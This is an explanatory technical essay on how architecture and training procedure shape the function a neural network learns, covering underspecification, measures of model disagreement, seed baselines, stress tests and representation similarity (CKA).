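# Architecture or training procedure: what determines the function a neural network learns

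## Why equal test accuracy leaves room for different functions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, puts each sum through a fixed curve called an activation function, and passes the results on. The last layer produces the answer, for instance one score for "cat" and one for "dog". Changing the weights usually changes the function. One exception is swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, which changes the list of weights but none of the answers. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) doubt that the distance between two networks' weights is a good measure of the distance between their functions, and instead compare the networks'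 outputs on the same inputs.

A network learns its weights from a training set, which pairs example inputs with the right answers. A loss function defines the training objective by scoring the network's outputs against those answers with a single number, the loss, which is higher when the outputs are worse. The optimiser lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space where the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses the gradient from a small batch of examples; Adam, the usual default, also rescales the step for each weight separately. Regularisation is anything added to favour some solutions that fit the training data over others, such as weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. A random number, the seed, fixes the starting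 weights and the order of the examples.

All of this is the training procedure. The architecture consists of the layers, connections and activation functions. The designer chooses it before training, and it determines which functions the network can express with different weights.

To check the result, researchers randomly hold back part of the data as a test set, so that the training and test data follow the same distribution. They then report accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network answers correctly.

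### How little an accuracy figure fixes

Two classifiers that are each 77% accurate on the same 100 inputs each get 23 wrong. Each input has only one right answer, so they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If they make identical mistakes on the same 23 inputs, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on entirely different inputs, they disagree on 46. Cases in between are also possible, and we can't determine which case holds from the two accuracies alone.

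Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a general limit for yes-or-no answers. If a baseline model has error rate R, a competitor whose error rate is at most ε higher can disagree with it on at most 2R + ε of the data. Their smallest example has 100 points with two yes-or-no features, 25 points for each of the four combinations, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four linear classifiers do this, each failing on a different combination. All four are 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree on 50 points, the most the limit allows, and all four never agree on any point.

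The bound on disagreement tightens as accuracy rises. Two models that are 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of the test inputs. But even models that agree on every label can assign very different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions on every case, but one assigns a particular case a risk of 9.3% and the other a risk of 40%.

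The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore classify the images correctly, one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels, and one on location. As long as the test images follow the same pattern, all three rules get the same score. If a star appears at the top left, however, the shape rule and the location rule give opposite answers.

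### Underspecification and the Rashomon effect

Underspecification means that many different functions do equally well on the training and test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions.

Suppose a model takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs w₁a + w₂b. In all the available data, b is twice a and the right answer is 10a. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 10, such as (2, 4) or (0, 5), then fit both the training set and the test set perfectly. But for a new input with a = 1 and b = 0, the weights (2, 4) give 2 and the weights (0, 5) give 0.

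D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule scores best on the data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink helps predict the label, the best-scoring model has to use it, and every well-trained copy would share the flaw. When a problem is underspecified, a good rule and a bad one score equally well, so two copies trained in the same way can learn different rules.

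Statisticians knew of this problem long before deep learning. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but tell different stories about them. Breiman's example is choosing the best five of 30 candidate variables for a regression, a formula that predicts a number. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and generally many of the resulting formulas have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each implies a different account of which variables matter. Researchers later formalized this idea as the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a given class whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best in that class.

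Predictive multiplicity, a term from Marx and colleagues, is narrower because it requires near-equal models to give conflicting answers to individual inputs. In the two-input example, the perfect weight pairs form a Rashomon set with no predictive multiplicity on the available data, since every pair answers every available input correctly. The pairs give different answers only on inputs where b is not twice a. *Position* (2026) uses "underspecification" to emphasize this kind of case, where models tie on the original task but diverge once conditions change. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, add that two models may give the same answer to the same input but base it on different features of that input.

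*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) ties the Rashomon effect to noise. When the outcome is partly random, as with criminal reoffending or equipment failure, no model predicts well, so users have to fall back on simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. The effect may be weaker in vision, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. The counting argument also suggests this, since near-perfect models can disagree on only a few test examples. Networks trained on clean data may still compute different functions. The stars and moons contain no noise, yet the three rules give different answers as soon as the images change.

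Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, object that the term "underspecification" suggests a full specification is possible with enough effort. In their view, each repair addresses only the problems someone has already observed. This seems right for large models, but the term is harmless if it means only that different functions have equal test accuracy, without implying that further specification could single one out.

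### What settles the choice

Training returns a single function, so something other than fit to the data must determine which one. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias. The standard definition, which Tom Mitchell gave in 1980 and Gordon and Desjardins quote, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice or error. Without such a basis, a model could not produce an answer for any input it had not seen.

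The two-input example is simple enough to show where such a preference can come from. Every row uses the same data and squared-error loss and ends at or near a perfect fit.

| Set-up | Weights reached | Answer for a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (4.4, 2.8) | 4.4 |
| Steps of equal size for both weights, from (0, 0) | (3.3, 3.3) | 3.3 |
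| A faint penalty on the sum of the weights' sizes | (0, 5) | 0 |
| A model with one shared weight, w(a + b) | (3.3, 3.3) | 3.3 |

Because b is always twice a, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. Starting from zero, the weights therefore move along the line through (1, 2) until the loss reaches zero, which gives the result in the first row. Changing the seed changes the starting point, so the weights move along a parallel line to a different end point. The equal-steps rule, a much simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient. Its tendency to reach (3.3, 3.3) is an implicit bias, meaning that it comes from the optimiser's path rather than from a term in the loss. Replacing squared error with absolute error would not change the first row, because the gradient would keep its direction, but it probably would change the result in a real network.

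The equal-steps rule is a choice of optimiser and the shared-weight model is a choice of architecture, but both produce the same function. No one could tell from the outputs alone which was used.

The preferences are harder to identify in real networks. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation. Their stars and moons example illustrates the role of architecture. They note that a convolutional network would by design be unable to sort the shapes by location, because it applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A fully connected network doesn't have this limitation.

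### Architecture or procedure, put as a question one can answer

*Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) defines a learning system as an architecture paired with an optimiser. If we replace the optimiser with the whole training procedure, we can study the question one part at a time. We can hold the data and architecture fixed, change something in the procedure, and see how much the learned function changes. Then we can hold the procedure fixed and change the architecture.

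Retraining a network with a new random seed changes the function it learns, so the effect of any other change has to be measured against that baseline. Cortesi and colleagues compare the disagreement between two optimisers with the disagreement among repeated runs of the same optimiser. If the two are about equal, switching optimisers changed the function no more than rerunning one of them would. Apicella and colleagues separate seed noise into starting weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training. An experimenter can give two optimisers the same starting weights and order of examples, but generally can't give two architectures the same starting weights, because they have different sets of weights.

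Even in a well-run comparison, how much the architecture matters depends on which architectures are tried. Switching between two similar convolutional networks is a smaller change than switching from a convolutional network to a transformer (the design behind most language models). There is no agreed scale for comparing a change of architecture with a change of optimiser. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have no precise way to compare architectures other than training them and looking at the results. The effects of architecture and optimiser can also depend on each other. If two optimisers produce distinct functions on one architecture but nearly the same function on another, no single percentage describes the optimiser's share of the influence.

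### Cases that fit under either heading

Some design choices are part of both the architecture and the training procedure. The best-known is batch normalisation, a layer that takes a unit's sums over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, analyse this layer as an implicit regulariser. It also changes the effect of other parts of the training procedure. Doubling all the weights that feed such a unit doubles the sums, their mean and their spread, so the division cancels the change and the function stays the same. The size of the weights still affects training, because a step of a given size changes the direction of a large weight vector less than that of a small one. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that growing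 weights therefore slow learning without changing the function. According to *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017), weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, stops regularising once normalisation layers are present and instead acts on the effective learning rate.

Output normalisation is similarly hard to classify as architecture or training procedure. One version divides the vector of final scores by its length before computing the loss. Another, cosine softmax, rescales the last layer's inputs and weights. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) counts both as loss functions and does not draw a firm line between losses and regularisers, since many regularisers are extra terms in the loss. Dividing all the scores by one positive number never changes which score is highest, so one can remove that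 step after training without changing any predicted label. Rescaling each class's weights separately can change the ranking, so the case for calling cosine softmax part of the architecture is stronger.

Activation functions are normally part of the architecture, but *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) learns them from data. A reviewer asked whether the learned functions were closer to a pretrained starting point than to an architecture, and the reply acknowledged that they carry more information than typical architectural choices.

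The last case is how the weights are written, which hardly looks like a choice. If the first weight in the two-input model is written as 3u and training adjusts u, the model can express exactly the same functions as before, but gradient descent from zero now ends with weights near (6.9, 1.5) instead of (2, 4). This changes the architecture, but it has an effect only because of the optimiser. Cortesi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing more generally that different ways of writing the same class of functions can lead training to different functions in that class.

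It is sensible to class normalisation layers as architecture, because they remain in place at inference, and output normalisation as part of the loss, as Kornblith and colleagues do. But an experiment that swaps either one does not cleanly separate the effect of architecture from that of training procedure.

### The two extreme views

On one view, architecture and data determine nearly everything about the function a network learns. The architecture fixes which functions are available, the data rule out most of them, and the optimiser is a way to find a good one quickly. This view has considerable merit, since no optimiser can produce a function that the architecture cannot express. Some researchers go further and hold that the architecture explains most of why networks generalise, even before gradient training is considered. Much practice assumes this view. Cortesi and colleagues observe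 that studies in financial forecasting commonly concentrate on architecture and data and use Adam as the default optimiser.

The opposing view is that the training procedure biases the learned function as much as the architecture does. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue this for the optimiser in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They reason that the functions training can reach are the ones that matter, and that the architecture alone does not determine them.

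Both sides can accept that an optimiser affects only speed when the loss has a single lowest point, and that it may affect the result when there are many. The two-input example has a line of lowest points, and large networks have far more freedom than that. The dispute is therefore about how much the training procedure changes the learned function. Perhaps the architectures in common use, trained on enough data, leave the procedure only trivial differences to settle. Scale does not obviously favour either view. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the choice of architecture matters less as models grow, and notes that starting weights or optimisers could supply different biases instead. If the architecture-first view is right, changing the loss, regularisation or optimiser should change the learned function only about as much as changing the seed does.

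## Measuring how far two models' outputs differ

Testing that prediction requires a measure of how far apart two functions are. Several such measures can be computed from the networks' outputs on the same inputs, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models.

### Comparing answers

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. It works on unlabelled data. But accuracy limits how far two models can disagree, so a rate of 5% is close to the maximum for two models that are 97% accurate and quite low for two that are 77% accurate. The rate also doesn't reflect how confident the models are in their answers.

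A second measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the inputs that both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) computed it from multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, HELM (71 language models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). Average agreement was 0.60 on HELM and 0.42 on Hugging Face. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 0.33 on HELM and 0.127 on Hugging Face, where most questions have more options. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. On Hugging Face, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company, though such models may also share training data or starting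 weights.

Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models could pick the same one. The measure also leaves out every input that only one model gets wrong. If both models get only one input wrong in common, and give the same wrong answer to it, they score a perfect 1 however much they disagree on other inputs.

Error consistency takes account of all the inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people, adapting a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ). One first finds the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, c_obs. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, chance alone would make this share

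c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models are each 77% accurate on 100 inputs, and are both right or both wrong on 86 of them. Independent models would match in this way on an expected fraction of 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646 of inputs, so κ = (0.86 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.60. The two models share 16 mistakes and each makes 7 of its own, whereas independent models would share about 5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if one of two equally accurate models copied the other's results on a randomly chosen fraction of inputs and behaved independently on the rest, κ would equal that fraction, which is about 60% in this example.

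Error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer a model gives. In the example, the models must disagree on the 14 inputs that only one of them gets right. They may or may not give the same wrong answer on the 16 inputs they both get wrong, so the disagreement rate could be anything from 14% to 30% with the same κ.

κ also corrects only partly for accuracy. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 60%, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if the weaker model repeats every mistake the stronger one makes. If exactly one model is perfect, κ is 0 whatever errors the other makes, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Estimates of κ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of models with a true κ of 0.5 and found that even with 400 inputs, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. They also reanalysed published comparisons and found that many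 of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

These problems affect how much we can conclude from the best-known result. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks on altered images, such as silhouettes and line drawings, and found that the networks made similar errors whatever their architecture, and were more consistent with one another than people were. This fits the view that architecture matters little, but all sixteen networks were convolutional and had been trained on the same photographs. A high κ also doesn't show that two models work the same way internally. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that always return the same list by different steps. This limitation doesn't matter for comparing functions, because the two algorithms compute the same function.

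### Comparing numerical outputs

For forecasts, probabilities and other numerical outputs, the natural measure is the root-mean-square (RMS) distance. For models f and g and inputs x₁ to x_N, it is

D(f, g) = √[ (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ]

When the models have several outputs, such as one probability per class, we add up the squared differences between corresponding outputs for each input, then average over inputs.

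The distance has the same units as the outputs, so it is easy to compare with the size of the models' errors. If two models have the same RMS error e, and their errors average zero and have correlation ρ, then the distance between their outputs is D = e√(2(1 − ρ)). Even when ρ is 0.99, the predictions differ by about 14% of e.

A single average can hide where the difference lies. A distance of 0.05 could mean that every prediction differs by 0.05, or that 1% of them differ by 0.5 and the rest are identical. The distance is also a poor guide to whether the models choose the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two options. Probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) lead to opposite answers at a distance of only 0.03, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) lead to the same answer at a distance of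 0.68.

Some studies instead report the correlation between two models' errors, which can be high even when their outputs differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three language models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and finds that the models' errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. But the same outcome enters both errors. If one model always forecast 30% and another always forecast 60%, their errors would correlate perfectly, though their forecasts would be 30 points apart on every question. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer architecture as possible causes, but a correlation between finished models can't distinguish between these causes.

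For language models, Goel and colleagues propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as κ but uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. To compute it, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products, and averages over questions. Chance agreement assumes that each model gives the right option its average probability, p̄₁ or p̄₂, and divides the remainder evenly among the wrong options. With four options per question this is

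c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/3

If both models assign the right option a probability of 0.7 on average, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 then gives a CAPA of (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

Unlike error consistency, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes confidence into account. However, a CAPA below 1 doesn't by itself show that two models differ. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Chance agreement is also 0.52, so the CAPA is 0. This is an extreme case, because real models are surer of some questions than others. Goel and colleagues confine their experiments to multiple-choice questions and leave a similar measure for free text as an open problem.

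| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Chosen answers | Confidence, and how much agreement accuracy alone would produce |
| Agreement on shared errors | Wrong answers, where both models err | Inputs that only one model gets wrong |
| Error consistency (κ) | Whether each model is right | Which wrong answer each model gives |
| RMS distance | Numerical outputs | Whether the chosen answer changes |
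| CAPA | Probabilities of the options | Identity, since exact copies can score below 1 |

### The seed baseline

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline from models that differ only in their random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the seed. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet's validation images. An experimenter who changed the loss function and found a disagreement rate of 16% would have no evidence that the loss function mattered.

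The size of this baseline probably depends on how long training lasts. Benjamin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network three times from different initial weights. The weights were far apart from the start, but the three functions began nearly the same, changed in nearly the same way early on, and diverged only late in training.

One can express the comparison as a ratio. Call an architecture together with its whole training procedure, apart from the seed, a recipe. In the version that Cortesi and colleagues use, W_A is the average distance between two runs of recipe A, W_B is the same for recipe B, and C is the average distance between a run of A and a run of B. The ratio is then

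R = C / [(W_A + W_B)/2]

If R is 2, switching recipes moves the predictions twice as far as rerunning one of them does.

Because R divides by the average of W_A and W_B, it can suggest a systematic shift where there is none if one recipe is much more repeatable than the other. Suppose that the runs of both recipes centre on the same average function. Runs of A land at a distance of 1 from it, in unrelated directions, while runs of B match it exactly. Two runs of A are then √2 ≈ 1.41 apart (W_A), two runs of B are 0 apart (W_B), and a run of A is 1 away from a run of B (C), so R is 1/0.71 = 1.41. For this reason Cortesi and colleagues also report a stricter ratio, which divides C by the larger of W_A and W_B. In the example it is 1/1.41 = 0.71, well below 1.

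The stricter ratio can miss real differences. In the same example, it would exceed 1 only if the average functions were more than 1 apart. Averaging squared distances avoids both problems. The average squared distance between recipes, minus half the sum of the two within-recipe averages, equals the squared distance between the average functions. In the example, this gives the correct value, 1 − (2 + 0)/2 = 0.

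Cortesi and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of the ratio by leaving out one whole run at a time, because the pairs of runs are far from independent. Thirteen runs of a recipe form 78 pairs, and each run appears in 12 of them.

When two training recipes share an architecture, an experimenter can also match the initial weights and the order of examples, so that only the recipe differs. If the matched models' outputs still differ more than those of two models trained with one recipe from different initial weights, seed noise can't explain the difference. Cortesi and colleagues found this in eleven of twelve comparisons of optimisers for forecasting stock volatility, though they used only three sets of initial weights. Each optimiser also had its own tuned step size and weight decay, so the experiment compares tuned training procedures and doesn't isolate the update rule.

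### When are two accuracies equal?

A claim that two models compute different functions despite equal accuracy also needs evidence that their accuracies are equal. Researchers often treat models as tied because a test found no difference in accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a test with too few runs or noisy training can miss a real difference. With three runs per recipe and accuracies that vary by two points from seed to seed, a gap of one point would usually go unnoticed.

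Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test presumes that the models differ by a meaningful amount and requires evidence that they don't. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The experimenter can call the models equivalent only if the data rule out differences larger than the margin in both directions.

Testing for a difference and testing for equivalence can give very different results. Cortesi and colleagues compared the average errors of 66 pairs of recipes and could not distinguish the recipes in 59 of them. Only 31 pairs passed the equivalence test with a margin just under 1% of the typical error. One pair had a detectable difference that was also shown to be smaller than the margin. They tried five margins and call the results exploratory. It is important to fix the margin in advance because almost any pair will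 pass if the margin is wide enough.

Even the accuracies of repeated runs need interpretation, because a test set is itself a sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, 1,000 times each. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a specific task. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution the test set was drawn from. Most of the apparent variation in quality therefore came from which examples the test set happened to contain. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were worse than others.

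The smaller BERT's scores varied between runs, so the runs must still have given different answers to some inputs. Over enough inputs, these differences mostly cancelled out.

### Inputs unlike the test set

The inputs discussed so far have mostly resembled the training data. Two studies from 2019 and 2020 showed that networks can differ much more on other inputs, even when only the random seed has changed.

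D'Amour and colleagues retrained models many times, checked that their ordinary test scores were nearly equal, and then gave them stress tests. A stress test may score subgroups of the data separately, use inputs from a different distribution, or alter single inputs in ways that should not affect the answer. For image classification, they used artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Besides the 50 copies of ResNet-50, they tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, which they fine-tuned with different seeds. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, and the disagreement rate between copies.

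| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on heavily pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on images with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is the clearest evidence that the copies learned different functions. For ResNet-50, it is more than twenty times the spread on ordinary images. The increase in disagreement on ObjectNet is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copies also make far more errors there. ResNet-50's disagreement rate is about two thirds of its error rate on both datasets.

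Other tests in the same study had similar results. Ten models for detecting eye disease, which differed only in their fine-tuning seed, varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Copies of BERT that resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy relied to very different degrees on stereotypes about which professions women hold.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs in which the subject and object trade places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. These results show that the runs had learned different rules, although the second range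 exaggerates the difference somewhat. Every such pair has the same form and the same right answer, so a general tendency to answer "yes" affects the whole score.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that failed behaved roughly as if they ignored word order, while the better runs used syntax. The paper also cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, meaning that the researchers could not find a path through the weights from a run in one group to a run in the other without the loss rising. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many minima are equally attractive to a learner with weak inductive biases, and that reducing the variation between runs may require stronger biases. Every run used the same architecture, data and training procedure, so the seed alone decided which rule a run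 learned. An experimenter who trained one model with each of two optimisers could have got 0% and 66% and wrongly attributed the difference to the optimiser.

Both studies are old, and their models are tiny compared with current language models. More recent comparisons, such as those by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, cover much larger models. But they compare models from different companies and do not retrain one recipe with many seeds, so they have no baseline for how much outputs differ when only the seed changes.

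### When test accuracy predicts the rest

Models that are more accurate on ordinary inputs are nonetheless often more accurate on unusual ones too. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models and more data improved scores on many stress tests, roughly in line with the improvement on the ordinary test. In their own results, likewise, BiT beats ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on every stress test in the table, and its copies disagree less on both datasets.

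The relationship no longer holds among copies of a network trained with the same recipe. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation for either network between a copy's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on corrupted images. The copies' ImageNet scores differ by about a tenth of a point, no more than would be expected if errors fell randomly among them, so there is hardly any real difference in quality that could correlate with the other scores. On ObjectNet, the copies differed by more than chance would explain, and among the BiT copies, ObjectNet accuracy correlated moderately with ImageNet accuracy.

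It also fails when rules that work equally well on the training data give different answers on the new inputs, as happened with BERT on the swapped sentences. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar case in genetics, where many neighbouring genetic variants carry almost the same information. They built 1,000 simple formulas that predict eye pressure from different choices among these variants. The formulas did about equally well on British patients, but a formula's performance on that group was only weakly correlated with its performance on other patients (rank correlation 0.135).

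The tracking result therefore helps in comparing a clearly better model with a clearly worse one. If two recipes have equal test accuracy, it predicts equal scores on other inputs too, but it does not indicate whether the models make the same mistakes there.

### Which inputs to compare on

Every distance in this section depends on the inputs chosen. Benjamin and colleagues define the distance between two functions over the distribution of the data, and a few hundred examples are enough to estimate it to within a few percent. But the estimate applies only to inputs from that distribution. In the earlier two-input example, the weight pairs that fit the data perfectly are at distance zero from one another, however many rows of data one collects.

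Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023), in *Black Boxes, White Noise*, used random inputs to look for copied models when no test data are available. They collected 56,355 classifiers from the code-sharing site GitHub and fed random numbers between −1 and 1 to classifiers with matching input and output formats. In tests on well-known datasets, comparing how two models ranked their outputs separated similar from dissimilar models with 94% accuracy. Models counted as similar, roughly, if they could do the same task, such as reading handwritten digits. The method is therefore useful for detecting theft, but much too coarse to distinguish two digit readers with the same accuracy. Nearly all random images also look like television static, so differences between models on them may be irrelevant to any image a person would use.

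A large distance on inputs chosen to expose a difference proves that two functions differ, but it doesn't show how often the difference would matter in use. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network with a random, fixed first layer, and show that two copies with different random layers can have the same test error. For either copy, there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects the other copy. This shift depends on the copy's random weights, so a fixed set of stress tests would be unlikely to include it.

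Looking inside the networks does not fully solve the problem either. Heljakka and colleagues argue that if two models represent the same inputs differently, there must be other inputs on which their outputs differ. This is plausible for most trained networks but not true of all networks. For example, one network can compute the larger of a and b as a + max(0, b − a), and another can compute it as b + max(0, a − b). Their intermediate values differ, but their outputs are the same for every input.

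The choice of inputs matters for safety because evaluators can test a model only on the situations they think of. Training is path-dependent if changing the seed, the order of the data or the optimiser can produce functions that do equally well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Two models could then pass the same safety evaluations but generalise differently in a situation nobody tested, and a careful study of one would be a poor guide to a retrained copy. If path dependence is weak, findings about one model should also apply to retrained copies.

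The BERT runs are direct evidence that path dependence can be strong. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, however, both find that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues add that switching to the Mamba architecture may not make the mistakes more diverse. But almost all of the evidence for similarity comes from multiple-choice benchmarks, and the BERT runs were also nearly indistinguishable on their benchmark. Their differences appeared only on sentences that swapped the doctor and the lawyer.

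## What internal representations show about function

Differences like those between the BERT runs would be easier to catch if signs of them appeared on ordinary inputs, and researchers have looked for such signs in the hidden layers. Two networks that give the same answers but represent the inputs differently may rely on different features, and their answers may diverge when those features conflict.

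A layer's representation is the activations it produces for a set of inputs. We can't compare two representations unit by unit, because the seventh unit in one network need not correspond to the seventh in another, and the two layers may have different numbers of units.

### Centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), now a standard way around this problem. CKA compares two layers by measuring the extent to which the same pairs of inputs are similar in both.

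To compute the linear version, run the same n inputs through both networks and record each layer's activations in a table, X or Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. Subtract each column's mean. Then, for every pair of inputs, multiply the two rows of X entry by entry and add up the products. This gives an n × n similarity matrix K = XXᵀ, in which a large positive entry means that the layer responds to the two inputs in much the same way. The same steps give L = YYᵀ for the other layer. Finally, treat K and L as two long lists of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

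CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

Suppose that layer A has one unit for species and one for size, while layer B has only a species unit.

| Photograph | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
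| Small cat | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Large dog | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Small dog | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every column already averages zero. The large cat's row of K is (2, 0, 0, −2) and its row of L is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives 4, as it does for each of the other three photographs, for a total of 16. The squared entries sum to 32 for K and 16 for L, so CKA is 16/√(32 × 16), or 0.71.

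CKA stays the same if we shuffle a layer's units, rotate its activations or multiply them all by the same number, but it changes if we scale some units more than others. Tripling the activations of layer A's size unit lowers the layer's CKA with layer B from 0.71 to 0.11, while dividing them by three raises it to 0.99. The next layer could adjust its weights to cancel either change, so the network would still compute the same function. The score of 0.99 is also misleading because a later layer could still base its answer entirely on size.

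Kornblith and colleagues rejected measures that ignore such stretching. They prove that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map can't distinguish layers with at least as many units as input examples, provided that the activations have full rank. They also argue that scale matters in training because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They add that networks trained from different initial weights tend to share the directions in which their activations vary most.

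A common check on a similarity measure such as CKA is to take two networks that differ only in their initial weights and see whether it rates each layer as most similar to its counterpart. Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that CKA picked the right layer 96% of the time for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, but 35% of the time for a small vision transformer. This suggests that CKA detects something repeatable in at least some trained networks.

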